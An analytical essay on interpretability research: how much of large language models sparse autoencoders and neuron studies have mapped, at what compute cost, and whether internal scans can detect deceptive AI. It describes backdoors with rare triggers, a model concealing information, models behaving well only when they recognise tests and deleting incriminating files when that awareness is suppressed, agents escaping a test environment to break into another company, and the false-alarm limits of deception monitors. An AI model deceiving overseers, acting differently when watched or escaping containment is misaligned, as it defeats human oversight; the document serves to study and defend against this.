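The clearest evidence for superposition would be a circuit in which later neurons recover a feature from a combination of earlier ones, none of which represents it alone. The car-and-dog circuit was supposed to be an example. If researchers searched many models systematically, finding hardly any such circuits would make Cammarata's argument much stronger, while confirming a few dozen would badly weaken it.

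Retraining a network from a different random start is another way to test whether networks pack unrelated features together arbitrarily. If they do, the pairings should change. If cats and cars instead share a neuron because both contain a V shape, new networks should often pair them again, along with flames, which also contain that shape.

Neither result would show whether neurons are more useful than the features of a sparse autoencoder. Testing that would require the same agents to describe both, at the same cost, and predict their responses to the same difficult texts. The comparison should also include random directions, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns in those as often as in neurons. Tigges and colleagues included such a baseline. More than one team should do the labelling. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a brain-imaging study in which groups that analysed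 the same data to answer the same question got different results.

The choice of texts could matter as much as the choice of unit. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests using jailbreaks, gibberish, strange tokens that make models malfunction, and random patterns that a model must learn within the prompt. An explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than someone could from reading the prompt alone. Neurons may have clear descriptions on ordinary text but lose them on inputs like these, as happened with Anthropic's attribution graph when the request for malware was disguised.

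## How much of a model has been mapped, and at what cost

Coverage is the share of a model's internal computation that a map accounts for. Published figures that could be read as coverage range from less than 0.01% to 98%, mostly because researchers use different denominators.

The best-known numbers come from Amodei, who says Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet but thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. That would put coverage at about 3%. The 30 million seems to include the dead features in the largest dictionary, and without them the share is 1.2%. That figure is a little too low, because some features that look dead are only rare. A feature for something that appears once in 100 million tokens has a 90% chance of looking dead in a test on 10 million tokens.

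Nobody has counted the concepts in a model, so the figure of a billion is a guess. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggests that a full map of a leading model may need billions or trillions of features. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 had 16 million features, and about 15 million of them worked.

| Features found | Share of 1 billion | Share of 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 34 million (Claude 3 Sonnet, all entries) | 3.4% | 0.0034% |
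| 12 million (Claude 3 Sonnet, working features) | 1.2% | 0.0012% |
| 15 million (GPT-4, working features) | 1.5% | 0.0015% |

There may be no fixed number of features from which to calculate the share mapped, because features split and merge as dictionaries grow. Researchers can instead start with concepts that the model almost certainly represents and check how many have a feature. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, the paper behind OpenAI's dictionary, describes a test with 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying the language or sentiment of a text. For each task, the researchers looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer. The test takes little compute, but it covers only concepts that somebody thought to include.

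### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

In October 2026 Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected to Cammarata's essay on neurons. According to Newsroom America, Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

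These figures measure different things. Cammarata estimated how many neurons people could describe, based on audits of a sample. That doesn't mean anyone has described 90% of them or worked out how they produce an answer together. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, which form about 102 billion pairs whose members are in different layers. If researchers had described every neuron but checked only 10 million of those pairs, coverage would be 100% of neurons but 0.01% of pairs. Counting pairs is too strict, because most of them probably don't matter much, but counting neurons is too generous for anyone who wants to know why the model did something.

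Hilton's number is hard to treat as a measurement because there is no agreed unit for "inner workings". It seems right as a rough claim that researchers understand very little of how the largest models compute. Even the features in a dictionary are often hard to interpret. OpenAI says that many of its GPT-4 features activate with no clear pattern, and that it has no good way to check whether an interpretation is valid.

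### Dark matter

Another way to measure coverage is to ask how well a dictionary reproduces the activations. With *x* for the original vector, *x̂* for the SAE's reconstruction and *x̄* for the average activation, the unexplained share is

unexplained share = average of |*x* − *x̂*|² / average of |*x* − *x̄*|²

An SAE that always returned the average activation would score 1, and a perfect one would score 0. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what makes up the reconstruction error, *x* − *x̂*. They used about 247,000 activations and public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

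They first tried to predict the error from the original activation with a linear formula. If an SAE has no feature that uses the third slot of the vector, its error always contains the whole third number, which a linear formula can reproduce. If such a formula predicts the error well, that suggests the SAE is missing whole groups of directions. The formula accounted for 15–72% of the variation in the error vector, depending on the SAE. Another linear formula accounted for 70–95% of the variation in the error's size. Large SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as small ones.

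The part that the formula couldn't predict is more worrying. As dictionaries grew, it stayed at roughly the same share of the total variation in the middle layers, with the number of active features held fixed. To use invented numbers, a small dictionary might leave 30% of the variation unexplained, of which the formula can predict 20 points and can't predict the other 10. A much larger one might leave 18%, with the predictable part down to 8 points and the unpredictable part still at 10. If the trend continues, no dictionary of this kind, however large, would leave less than 10% unexplained in this example.

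Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on the two parts of the error separately. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well and learned features that were harder to interpret. The unpredictable part may therefore contain noise or structure that SAEs can't represent, and probably doesn't consist only of ordinary features that a bigger dictionary would find. A better method for choosing the active features reduced this part of the error only slightly. Using the output of SAEs at earlier points in the model reduced it more, so those SAEs can supply some of what one dictionary misses.

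The unexplained part affects the model's predictions. When the researchers ran the model with each part of the error left out, the loss rose roughly in proportion to the size of the part removed. Earlier work by Gurnee had suggested that SAE errors damage predictions more than random changes of the same size. Two later studies found that this difference disappears if the random change points from one real activation towards another, which is a fairer comparison.

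### 98% or 10%

OpenAI's researchers also replaced GPT-4's activations with their SAE's reconstruction and let the rest of the model continue. By a common measure, the SAE preserved 98.2% of performance:

recovered share = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

"Zeros" means setting the whole residual stream to zero at that point, which damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* therefore proposes measuring the training compute needed to reach the same loss. GPT-4 with the SAE inserted had the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

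Both figures can describe the same result. Suppose the normal loss is 2.00, the loss with zeros is 12.00 and the loss with the SAE is 2.18. The recovered share is 9.82 / 10, or 98.2%. But if lowering the loss from 2.18 to 2.00 takes ten times the training compute, the model with the SAE has the same loss as a model trained with 10% of the compute.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. He argued that many people outside the field had missed this. Studying circuits of SAE features means inserting SAEs at several layers at once, which could lower performance further. Leo Gao, lead author of OpenAI's paper, largely agreed. Neel Nanda also agreed but said it is difficult to find the right curve for converting loss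 into compute, and guessed that SAEs could still be useful.

The 10% figure does not measure the share of GPT-4's features in the dictionary. Bushnaq notes that an SAE could capture only half of a model's features, or a tenth, and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit. This is possible because predicting most tokens in ordinary text doesn't require most of what a model has learned.

None of these measures requires anyone to understand the features. For GPT-2 small, OpenAI's researchers tried one that does. They described each feature by a set of short token patterns, predicted its activations from those patterns alone, and ran the model with the predicted activations. The loss was lower than that of a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it. This is a low bar, because a bigram model captures very little beyond common pairs such as "San Francisco".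 The researchers had chosen a method that needed little compute but could describe only simple patterns, and better descriptions would presumably score higher. Still, this test is closer to what coverage ought to mean than the other two, because it counts only the explained part of the model.

### Rare concepts

Some features are missing because they are rare. Engels and colleagues report that Templeton and colleagues studied groups of concepts such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a concept's frequency predicts whether an SAE learns it.

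This follows from the training loss. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction *p* of tokens, and leaving it out of the dictionary adds *s* to the squared error on each of those tokens. Giving it an entry then lowers the average squared error by *p* × *s*. Because the number of entries is limited, training favours common features over rare ones with the same *s*.

A dictionary has to be larger to include rarer concepts. Suppose the most common concept occurs on one token in ten, the second on one in twenty, the third on one in thirty, and so on, which is roughly how word frequencies behave. A dictionary with *n* entries can then cover concepts down to a frequency of 0.1 / *n*. With 16 million entries, the limit is one occurrence in 160 million tokens. Covering a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens takes 100 million entries, and a concept ten times rarer needs a dictionary ten times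 larger. Real dictionaries cover less, because they also use entries to split common features, as with the hundred or so features for "the".

Training data also contains few examples of rare concepts. In the 40 billion tokens that OpenAI used for its GPT-4 dictionary, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens appears about 40 times.

### Shapes that are not directions

A dictionary can also reconstruct the activations perfectly and still miss how the model organises them. Earlier work by Engels and others found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama. Suppose a model stores the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, with day *d* at

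(cos(360° × *d*/7), sin(360° × *d*/7))

A model that represents the days of the week as points on a circle can work out what day it will be in three days by rotating today's point three-sevenths of a circle, or about 154 degrees. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) would probably learn seven features, one for each day. These features would leave out the circle, the order of the days and the rotation, which the model uses to calculate, even though every label would be correct and the reconstruction error could be zero. To learn how the model counts days, someone would have to notice that seven of the SAE's millions of directions lie in one plane.

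Engels and colleagues also mention that other researchers found "onion-like" representations in small artificial networks. These representations don't fit into any linear subspace. It is not yet known how common such shapes are in large language models. If they are common, the number of features isn't a good measure of coverage, because the same circle could appear as seven features in one dictionary and fourteen in another.

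### What a dictionary costs

OpenAI's 16-million-feature dictionary covers one point in GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through. A dictionary with that many features for one layer of Olmo 3 7B, a much smaller model, would have about 131 billion weights, almost 19 times as many as the model itself. Olmo's residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, and each feature needs an encoder direction and a decoder direction of that width, which gives 2 × 16 million × 4,096 weights. Saving that layer's activations for 40 billion tokens would take about 330 terabytes.

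A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, which gives about 3 × 10²² operations for this dictionary. Most features are inactive at any moment, so software that skips multiplications by zero could cut that to roughly a sixth. Dictionaries for all 32 layers would then take about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, or two-thirds of the roughly 2.5 × 10²³ needed to train a model of this size on 6 trillion tokens.

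Sixteen million features may be only a small part of the total, and larger dictionaries also need more data. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* reports that for GPT-4 the number of training tokens needed grew roughly as *n*^0.65, where *n* is the number of features. The number of operations therefore grows as *n*^1.65. Going from 16 million features to a billion multiplies the operations by about 900, and in the example, training the dictionaries would take some 600 times as many operations as training the model. The real figure could be higher, because the trend can't continue forever. If data grows more slowly than the dictionary, each feature eventually has almost no examples to learn from.

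This fits with Anthropic's 2024 statement that finding all the features with the method it was using would take vastly more computation than training the model took. To reduce the computation, OpenAI's researchers suggested splitting the dictionary into experts, as some language models are, so that only part of it has to run for each token.

Studying neurons avoids this expense, because Shone, Dunlap and others can use the model's neurons without training anything. That is a strong practical argument for studying neurons, whatever the truth about superposition. Researchers would still have to pay to describe the neurons and trace their connections, and MLP neurons don't cover attention.

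### Why larger models are harder

Larger models are harder to map. When OpenAI's researchers compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, the larger ones needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

The number of possible interactions between neurons grows faster than the number of neurons. In inneratom-ai's measurements of Gemma 3, the smallest model has 14,000 neurons per token, which form 98 million pairs. The largest has 286,000, which form 41 billion pairs, more than 400 times as many. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, but researchers had found only a small number by the time he wrote.

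Models also do much longer tasks now. The GPT-4 dictionary was trained on passages of 64 tokens, which OpenAI's researchers say may be too short for the model's most interesting behaviour. A feature for "this step contradicts an instruction from 50,000 tokens ago" could not have been active in that data. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team as writing in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought.

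A model trained from scratch needs a new map, but an update to an existing model may require less new mapping. In a November 2026 case study, Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in the original training. If that holds generally, many labels would still apply after an update, and researchers could concentrate on what changed.

People outside the company that built a model usually can't map it. testingthewaters thinks at least some of Goodfire's findings about neurons in open models should carry over to companies' private models, but outsiders can't check. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Henry reports that outside investigators couldn't even send a prompt to the main model involved, and that OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

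### The text used for the scan

SAEs and most descriptions of neurons depend on the text that researchers run through the model. testingthewaters argues that the choice of text matters enormously, because people want interpretability to warn them about behaviour in situations nobody has seen yet.

A scan can miss a hidden behaviour that has a rare trigger. Suppose someone has trained a model to leak passwords when it reads an odd phrase that appears once in 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. A scan based on 10 billion tokens has a 90% chance of never including the phrase. If the phrase activates a feature of its own, the dictionary won't have an entry for that feature. If it activates a neuron that otherwise responds to Colorado, researchers will label the neuron "Colorado", and the label will pass every test on ordinary text.

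A backdoor's trigger can be ordinary. Hubinger and colleagues gave code-writing models a backdoor triggered by the year 2024. Any large dictionary would probably contain features for 2024 and for writing code. But if each occurs independently in one text in a thousand, they occur together in only one in a million. Researchers could map both features and still have almost no examples of what they do in combination.

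Researchers can look beyond a fixed collection of text by having agents write new passages, as Tigges and colleagues did. This helps most when an agent already has some idea of what a neuron responds to. An agent that has found that a neuron responds to Colorado would have no reason to guess that it also responds to a secret phrase.

The weights are a more promising place to look, because they contain the behaviour whether or not anyone triggers it. Suppose a neuron has input weights of (1, 0) in the original model and (1, 0.8) after the secret training, and the second input measures the trigger. On ordinary text that input is zero, so the neuron gives the same output in both models. Subtracting the original weights from the new ones gives (0, 0.8). This shows which input's weight changed, though somebody still has to work out what that input means.

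Shone and Dunlap did something similar with real models, comparing the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions. Their sample included models that researchers had deliberately given backdoors, and they built auditing methods that find the trained behaviour from the weights. Their result disproves the strongest version of the argument, that a scan can find only what its text triggers. But the method needs a clean earlier version for comparison. If the fault arose during the model's original training, the nearest substitute is a copy saved partway through, and a great many other weights will also have changed between two such copies.

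## From a map to a diagnosis

Above all, people hope that a scan would expose a model that deceives its developers. The argument that it could has five premises:

1. When a model deceives someone, something in its activations represents the deception.
2. The scan has a unit (a neuron, a feature or a probe's direction) that responds to deception and not to other things.
3. People have described that unit correctly.
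4. The scan includes the unit and reads it in the situations where the model would deceive.
5. A positive reading predicts what the model will do, and a clean scan shows that it won't deceive.

The checkup Amodei hopes for depends on something close to all five premises. If each held for 90% of deceptive models, independently of the others, all five would hold for only about 59% (0.9⁵).

### Whether deception leaves a trace

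A model can make a misleading statement even if nothing inside it marks that statement as false. Suppose users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and training on those ratings teaches a model to repeat what the user seems to believe. The model would then tell the inventor of a perpetual-motion machine that the design is promising. This mechanism gives the same answers as one that reports the truth whenever the user is right, so it is hard even to collect examples that distinguish the two.

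The objection holds for flattery but is weaker for planned deception. A model that hides a theft from an auditor for several weeks has to keep track of what happened, what the auditor knows and which story it has already told. That information has to be in the model's activations or in text it writes for itself, though not necessarily in a form anyone would recognise as a "deception" feature.

Anthropic found a trace of this kind in an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. In one test, the model searched the web for news about interpretability, and an AI auditor simulating the search engine returned invented reports that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model told the user that the field was making progress and didn't mention the reports. Researchers then checked which of about 3 million SAE features were active. A feature for prompt injections (instructions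 or claims planted in a text to manipulate the model) fired on the search results. Features for ignoring prompt injections and for "holding back one's true thoughts" fired before the model answered, and a "fake explanations" feature also fired during the answer.

Anthropic concluded that the model had correctly recognized the reports as a trick and that it represented its silence as concealment. A separate check supported this conclusion. Researchers had the model write 30 analyses of the conversation from an outsider's point of view, and 12 raised the possibility that the answer was uncooperative or deceptive.

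This is decent evidence for the first premise, at least in one model. But the same pattern also appeared in several ordinary training transcripts, including one in which the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals. Developers want models to ignore such instructions, so an alarm attached to the "holding back" feature would have gone off in response to good behavior.

### Lying, and reading about a liar

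A feature might fire both when a model lies and when it reads a story about someone lying. The first premise would still hold, because the lie leaves a trace, but that trace wouldn't distinguish a dishonest model from one reading about dishonesty.

Anthropic found a real feature with a similar problem in Claude Opus 4.5. It fired on descriptions of scams, often involving a false identity, and raised the scores of words such as "fake" and "disguise". It also fired when a user practising for a call-centre job asked the model to play a customer, which deceives nobody. Anthropic suggests a harmless explanation, that the model was checking whether the role-play was deceptive so that it could refuse if necessary. But Anthropic could not rule out that the model regarded the role-play as deceptive.

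An obvious reply is to combine several readings. Suppose a model also has one feature for "the assistant is speaking" and another for "this is fiction", and each of the three is either 0 or 1. A detector could add the first two, subtract the third and raise an alarm at 2:

| Situation | Deception | Assistant speaking | Fiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies to a user | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Reads a novel about a swindler | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
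| Writes a story about a swindler | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answers a question honestly | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Warns a user about a scam | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Lies to a user who has asked for a role-play | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The detector classifies the first four rows correctly, so combining features solves the original problem. It gets the last two rows wrong, raising a false alarm about an honest warning and missing a lie told under cover of a game. More features could fix those cases, but each one adds new errors.

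Lying is hard to detect because it is a mismatch between what a model represents as true and what it leads someone to believe, and a single unit for the topic of deception measures neither. A circuit connecting the two would be much better evidence, but nobody has a general method for finding one.

### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

A probe needn't rely on any single feature. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind, compared probes with SAE features on a related task, detecting whether a user's prompt to the model Gemma 2 9B had a harmful purpose.

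They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts came with jailbreaks, and some harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

SAE features did worse than an ordinary linear probe on the new prompts. The researchers had expected them to do better, because they thought a detector made of a few meaningful features would be less likely to rely on accidents of the training data. The probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 99.9% of the time. The best single feature could not fit the training set. About 20 features together could, but they still did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only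 about half the gap.

Lost information explains some of this. A probe given only the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts before the extra training. At that level, it would misrank about one pair in 20, instead of one in 1,000. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have done badly. Smith and colleagues could not tell which explanation mattered most.

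The comparison slightly disadvantaged SAEs in one way. Using an SAE feature for question marks, the researchers had found that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They corrected this, which removed a false clue that the ordinary probe might otherwise have learned. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simple methods without SAEs were about as good at finding such flaws, and that adding SAE probes to a collection of ordinary ones did not consistently improve results.

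After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the Google DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority. Defenders of SAEs can answer that the task supplied the thousands of labelled examples that probes need, and that SAEs help most when there are none. The team largely agrees. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which explains the team's change of direction, describes SAEs as powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but recommends building a dataset once there is something definite to study. Nanda draws the same distinction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

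Deception falls between the two cases. Researchers know roughly what to look for, but most of the labelled examples come from models they instructed or trained to lie. A probe fitted to those examples may detect the instruction instead of the lie. The 99.9% figure doesn't resolve this problem, because a harmful purpose is present in the user's text, whereas deception depends on what the model does with that text.

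### Testing the label by suppressing the feature

A unit that separates the right cases can still have the wrong description, as Anthropic's researchers found with the features for addition. The best way to test a description is to change the unit and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the description predicts. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports such an experiment, run on a commercial model before its release.

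The model had become good at recognising tests. The researchers gave it 100 artificial scenarios in which it could misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence of its own misconduct before an inspection. It misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80 it wrote that the situation looked like a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on recognising that it was being tested.

The researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and looked for features that had become more active on such scenarios during the later stages of training. They picked four, labeled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". None of these labels means "this is a test", so the connection was still a guess. They added six related features and four directions calculated from pairs of prompts. For example, they calculated one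 direction by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then suppressed each of the 14 directions in turn while running the model on the scenarios.

Every one of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave. The researchers repeated the experiment on two other sets of scenarios, with weaker results:

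| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, unmodified | Misbehaved, unmodified | Misbehaved, with a direction suppressed | Misbehaved, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial temptations | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

On the artificial temptations, the researchers also suppressed ten random features equally strongly. This caused a smaller drop in talk of tests and no misbehaviour, so it is unlikely that just any sufficiently strong intervention would have had the same effect.

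The result supports the guess about what the directions mean, but there are other explanations. If a direction were a mixture of "this is a test" and "behave ethically", suppressing it would weaken both, and the result would be the same. Anthropic can't rule this out, although the contrasting prompts didn't mention good or bad behaviour. Suppression may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one case, the altered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which was unusual.

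The misalignment rate of roughly 8% reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is the highest from 14 interventions on one set of scenarios, in a model whose activations the researchers had altered. It doesn't measure how the normal model behaves when it believes a situation is real, so the essay overstates the result when it presents the experiment as revealing that the model was misaligned at that rate. The essay makes a better point about methods, which is that the most effective direction came from a single pair of prompts rather than from the SAE.

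The effects were smaller when Anthropic repeated the study on Claude Opus 4.5, after removing some of the training it suspected of causing the problem. In conversations with an automated auditor, random features also increased misbehaviour, though by less than the chosen features did. In tests of deception and flattery, random directions sometimes had as much effect as the chosen ones. Without these random controls, the researchers could easily have reported a finding that was mostly a side effect of the intervention.

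The underlying issue remains. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

### Faults in the unmapped part

Coverage is low by most measures, so the fourth premise looks weak. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda asks whether people would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure they hadn't missed deception.

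A reader of the essay replied that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% where deception might be. They wouldn't have to prove that the missing part was harmless, because the model would no longer contain it.

Nanda thought this might work, but only under a stricter definition of "understand" than researchers use now. One of his concerns was that the exact value of an activation can carry information not covered by its label. Suppose a feature for French cities normally has an activation of 8.0 when Paris appears, but 8.3 if the text also contains a secret trigger. The supposedly understood part of the model would pass on the 8.3, and the hidden behaviour could survive. Another reader objected that existing explanations account for roughly 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they address. At that level, a model reduced to the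 parts people understand would be of little use.

Finding a fault may require much less coverage than ruling one out. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an auditing game that tested this. They trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of pleasing the automated scoring systems that developers use in training, even at the user's expense. The model learned about these systems' supposed quirks, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, from documents the researchers had made up. Four teams that didn't know the objective then had to find out what was wrong.

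The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. Their methods included SAEs, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, failed. Amodei writes that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively.

This is encouraging because the teams had to find a fault that nobody had described to them. How much interpretability contributed is less clear. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The training data included the invented documents, which gave any team that found them a large part of the answer without looking inside the model. Developers have their own training data, but outside auditors usually don't have access to it. The game also included no healthy model,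 so it didn't measure how often a team would report a hidden objective where none existed.

Researchers can also look for unexpected faults by exaggerating the difference between two versions of a model. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic adjusted the score of every possible next token like this:

exaggerated score = new score + *α* × (new score − old score)

If a token scores 1.5 in the old version and 2.0 in the new one, setting *α* to 1 raises its score to 2.5. The exaggerated model's responses mentioned tests more frequently, and often sooner. They were also blunter, sometimes offering a "reality check" to users who had their facts wrong. The method needs no features or labels, but it can only exaggerate what changed between versions, so a fault present in both would stay as hard to see.

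### What a reading predicts

Even if a scan finds an active feature and the label is correct, the fifth premise still requires the reading to predict what the model will do. In the Sonnet 4.5 study, the researchers tested this on an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved more often. They collected ten responses to each of the 100 artificial scenarios and excluded the responses that mentioned a test. In the rest, the activations of the four original features distinguished good behaviour from bad only weakly, though better than chance.

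A feature can therefore influence behaviour and still be a poor predictor of it. High blood pressure causes heart attacks, but a doctor can't tell from a reading which patients will have one this year. Nanda likewise argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a suspicious internal signal isn't enough to call a model misaligned.

It may still be enough to start an investigation. In the case of the invented news reports, the features suggested that the model was treating the reports as a trick, and the researchers could then test this in another way. This use is more modest and more realistic than the one in the fifth premise.

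A scan that finds no problem is harder to interpret than one that finds something. Anthropic looked at which features had changed most during Claude Sonnet 4.5's later training and found that none of them concerned deception or secrecy, but said this did not conclusively rule out deception.

A clean scan should still count for something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and has a scan that detects 70% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If the scan finds nothing, the chance that the model is deceptive falls to

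(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 3.4%.

That reduction is useful, but the 70% detection rate comes from planted faults. If the scan detects only 10% of models that became deceptive on their own, a clean result lowers the chance of deception from 10% to 9.5%. The developer couldn't tell from a clean scan which calculation applied.

### Nine true alerts among ten thousand

Developers may also want to scan every conversation for signs of deception, where real cases are probably much rarer than in the psychopathy example. Suppose 10 conversations in a million are deceptive, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch 9 deceptive conversations and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so only about one alert in 1,100 would be real.

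With *p* for the share of bad cases, *t* for the share of them that the detector catches and *f* for the false-alarm rate,

share of alerts that are real = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0009%, or one in 110,000. The example's 1% rate is reasonable, since Anthropic set a monitor to flag about 1% of harmless transcripts in one of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A score like the probe's 99.9% measures how well a detector ranks pairs of cases, so even a detector with a nearly perfect score can give too many false alarms at the strict threshold that rare cases require.

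At ten minutes each, reading 10,000 conversations would take a person most of a working year. A second, more expensive check could greatly reduce this reading. If it also catches 90% of bad cases and flags 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, about 8 real alerts and 100 false ones remain, which a person can read in a few days.

The errors may not be independent, though. Suppose half of the first 10,000 false alarms come from fiction or role-play, and the second check also wrongly flags 80% of these. More than 4,000 false alarms would then remain instead of 100. A feature that responds to stories about lying as well as to actual lying is therefore a bigger problem than its false-alarm rate suggests, if other detectors make the same error.

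False alarms would be less of a problem for a developer who scans whole models. With ten models a year, one yes-or-no result per model and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the developer would expect one false alarm in a decade. If the scan instead checked 1,000 worrying features separately at the same rate, it would give about ten abnormal readings for every healthy model, just as testing many voxels separately produced false positives in the dead salmon.

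### One layer among several

Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic path, perhaps the only one, to highly reliable safeguards against deceptive AI. He rejects both claims in his 2025 essay. He argues that people who distrust behavioural tests hold interpretability to a lower standard. A model can behave well because it recognises a test, but researchers can also overlook features, misread them or explain only a fraction of what a model does. He doubts that current lines of research in either area will produce highly reliable safeguards for systems far more intelligent than people. By "highly reliable" he means roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, though he isn't sure of the best definition.

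Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth having as one layer of defence among several. Probes take so little compute that they can run all the time, and they could trigger a more demanding check when they fire. Internal methods could also make behavioural tests more trustworthy, as they did when Anthropic suppressed a model's awareness of being tested. A flawed method still helps if its mistakes differ from those of the other methods. If behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and a scan misses 40%, the two together miss 8% when their errors are independent. But the scan adds nothing if it misses every model that the tests miss. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Nanda thinks a method that catches 90% of the relevant concepts 90% of the time should help a lot when combined with other techniques.

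One reader of Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* thought he trusted behavioural methods too much. AI companies put far more effort into shaping what a commercial model says than researchers put into their experimental models. Asking a model whether it has hidden goals may therefore work well in a study but badly on a real product, whose activations could be more reliable evidence than its answers. Another reader thought that even Nanda's view gave too large a role to reading a model's internals. Evidence from inside a model might not convince anyone else that it is deceptive, and it doesn't obviously help people safely use a model they already know is scheming against them.

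The first objection seems right about experimental models, but it shows only that activations may be more reliable than the model's output, not that they are reliable. A model's internals might also come to produce misleading scans. The second objection is a fair point about priorities, but a developer who doesn't yet know whether a model is deceptive still needs a way to find out.

Nanda makes one large exception to his pessimism, for the case where many AI systems do interpretability research, because he doesn't feel able to predict what would happen. They could, for instance, inspect every feature in a dictionary in detail, although he would expect other safety work to be a better use of their time.

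## Partial readings in place of a complete map

A partial reading answers one question about a model's state at one moment, such as which language the model infers the user speaks. Unlike a complete map, it leaves the rest of the model unexplained. Unlike a screening test, it can be about anything, including things nobody thought to look for, but its error rate is usually unknown.

A probe gives the simplest kind of reading, a number. Since late 2025, researchers have built tools that produce words or whole paragraphs. These readings are much easier to use but in some ways harder to check.

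### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them in plain language. Researchers replace one of the oracle's token vectors with a vector saved from the model they are studying, and put a question after it.

The oracle needs training examples with known answers. One way to get them is to start a conversation with an instruction, such as to bring up quantum mechanics, and save activations from later in the conversation. The instruction, which the oracle is never given, then provides the answer to a question about what the assistant is meant to discuss.

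In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on conversations of this kind. They found that adding classification tasks and the prediction of nearby text improved the answers further, even on tasks unlike those used in training. In one test, they fine-tuned a model to play *Taboo*, where it had to help a user guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the aim of the game and the secret word from the model's activations.

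An oracle can also give a right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose a user writes "my patients keep asking about this drug", and researchers ask the oracle whether the model has inferred that the user is a doctor. The activations carry traces of the words, so the oracle could reconstruct "my patients" and infer "doctor" itself, even if the model had not. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and warns that it makes oracles hard to evaluate. The *Taboo* test is less exposed to this problem because the secret word is in the model's weights and needn't appear in the text, though an oracle could still infer "tree" from a reconstructed hint about leaves.

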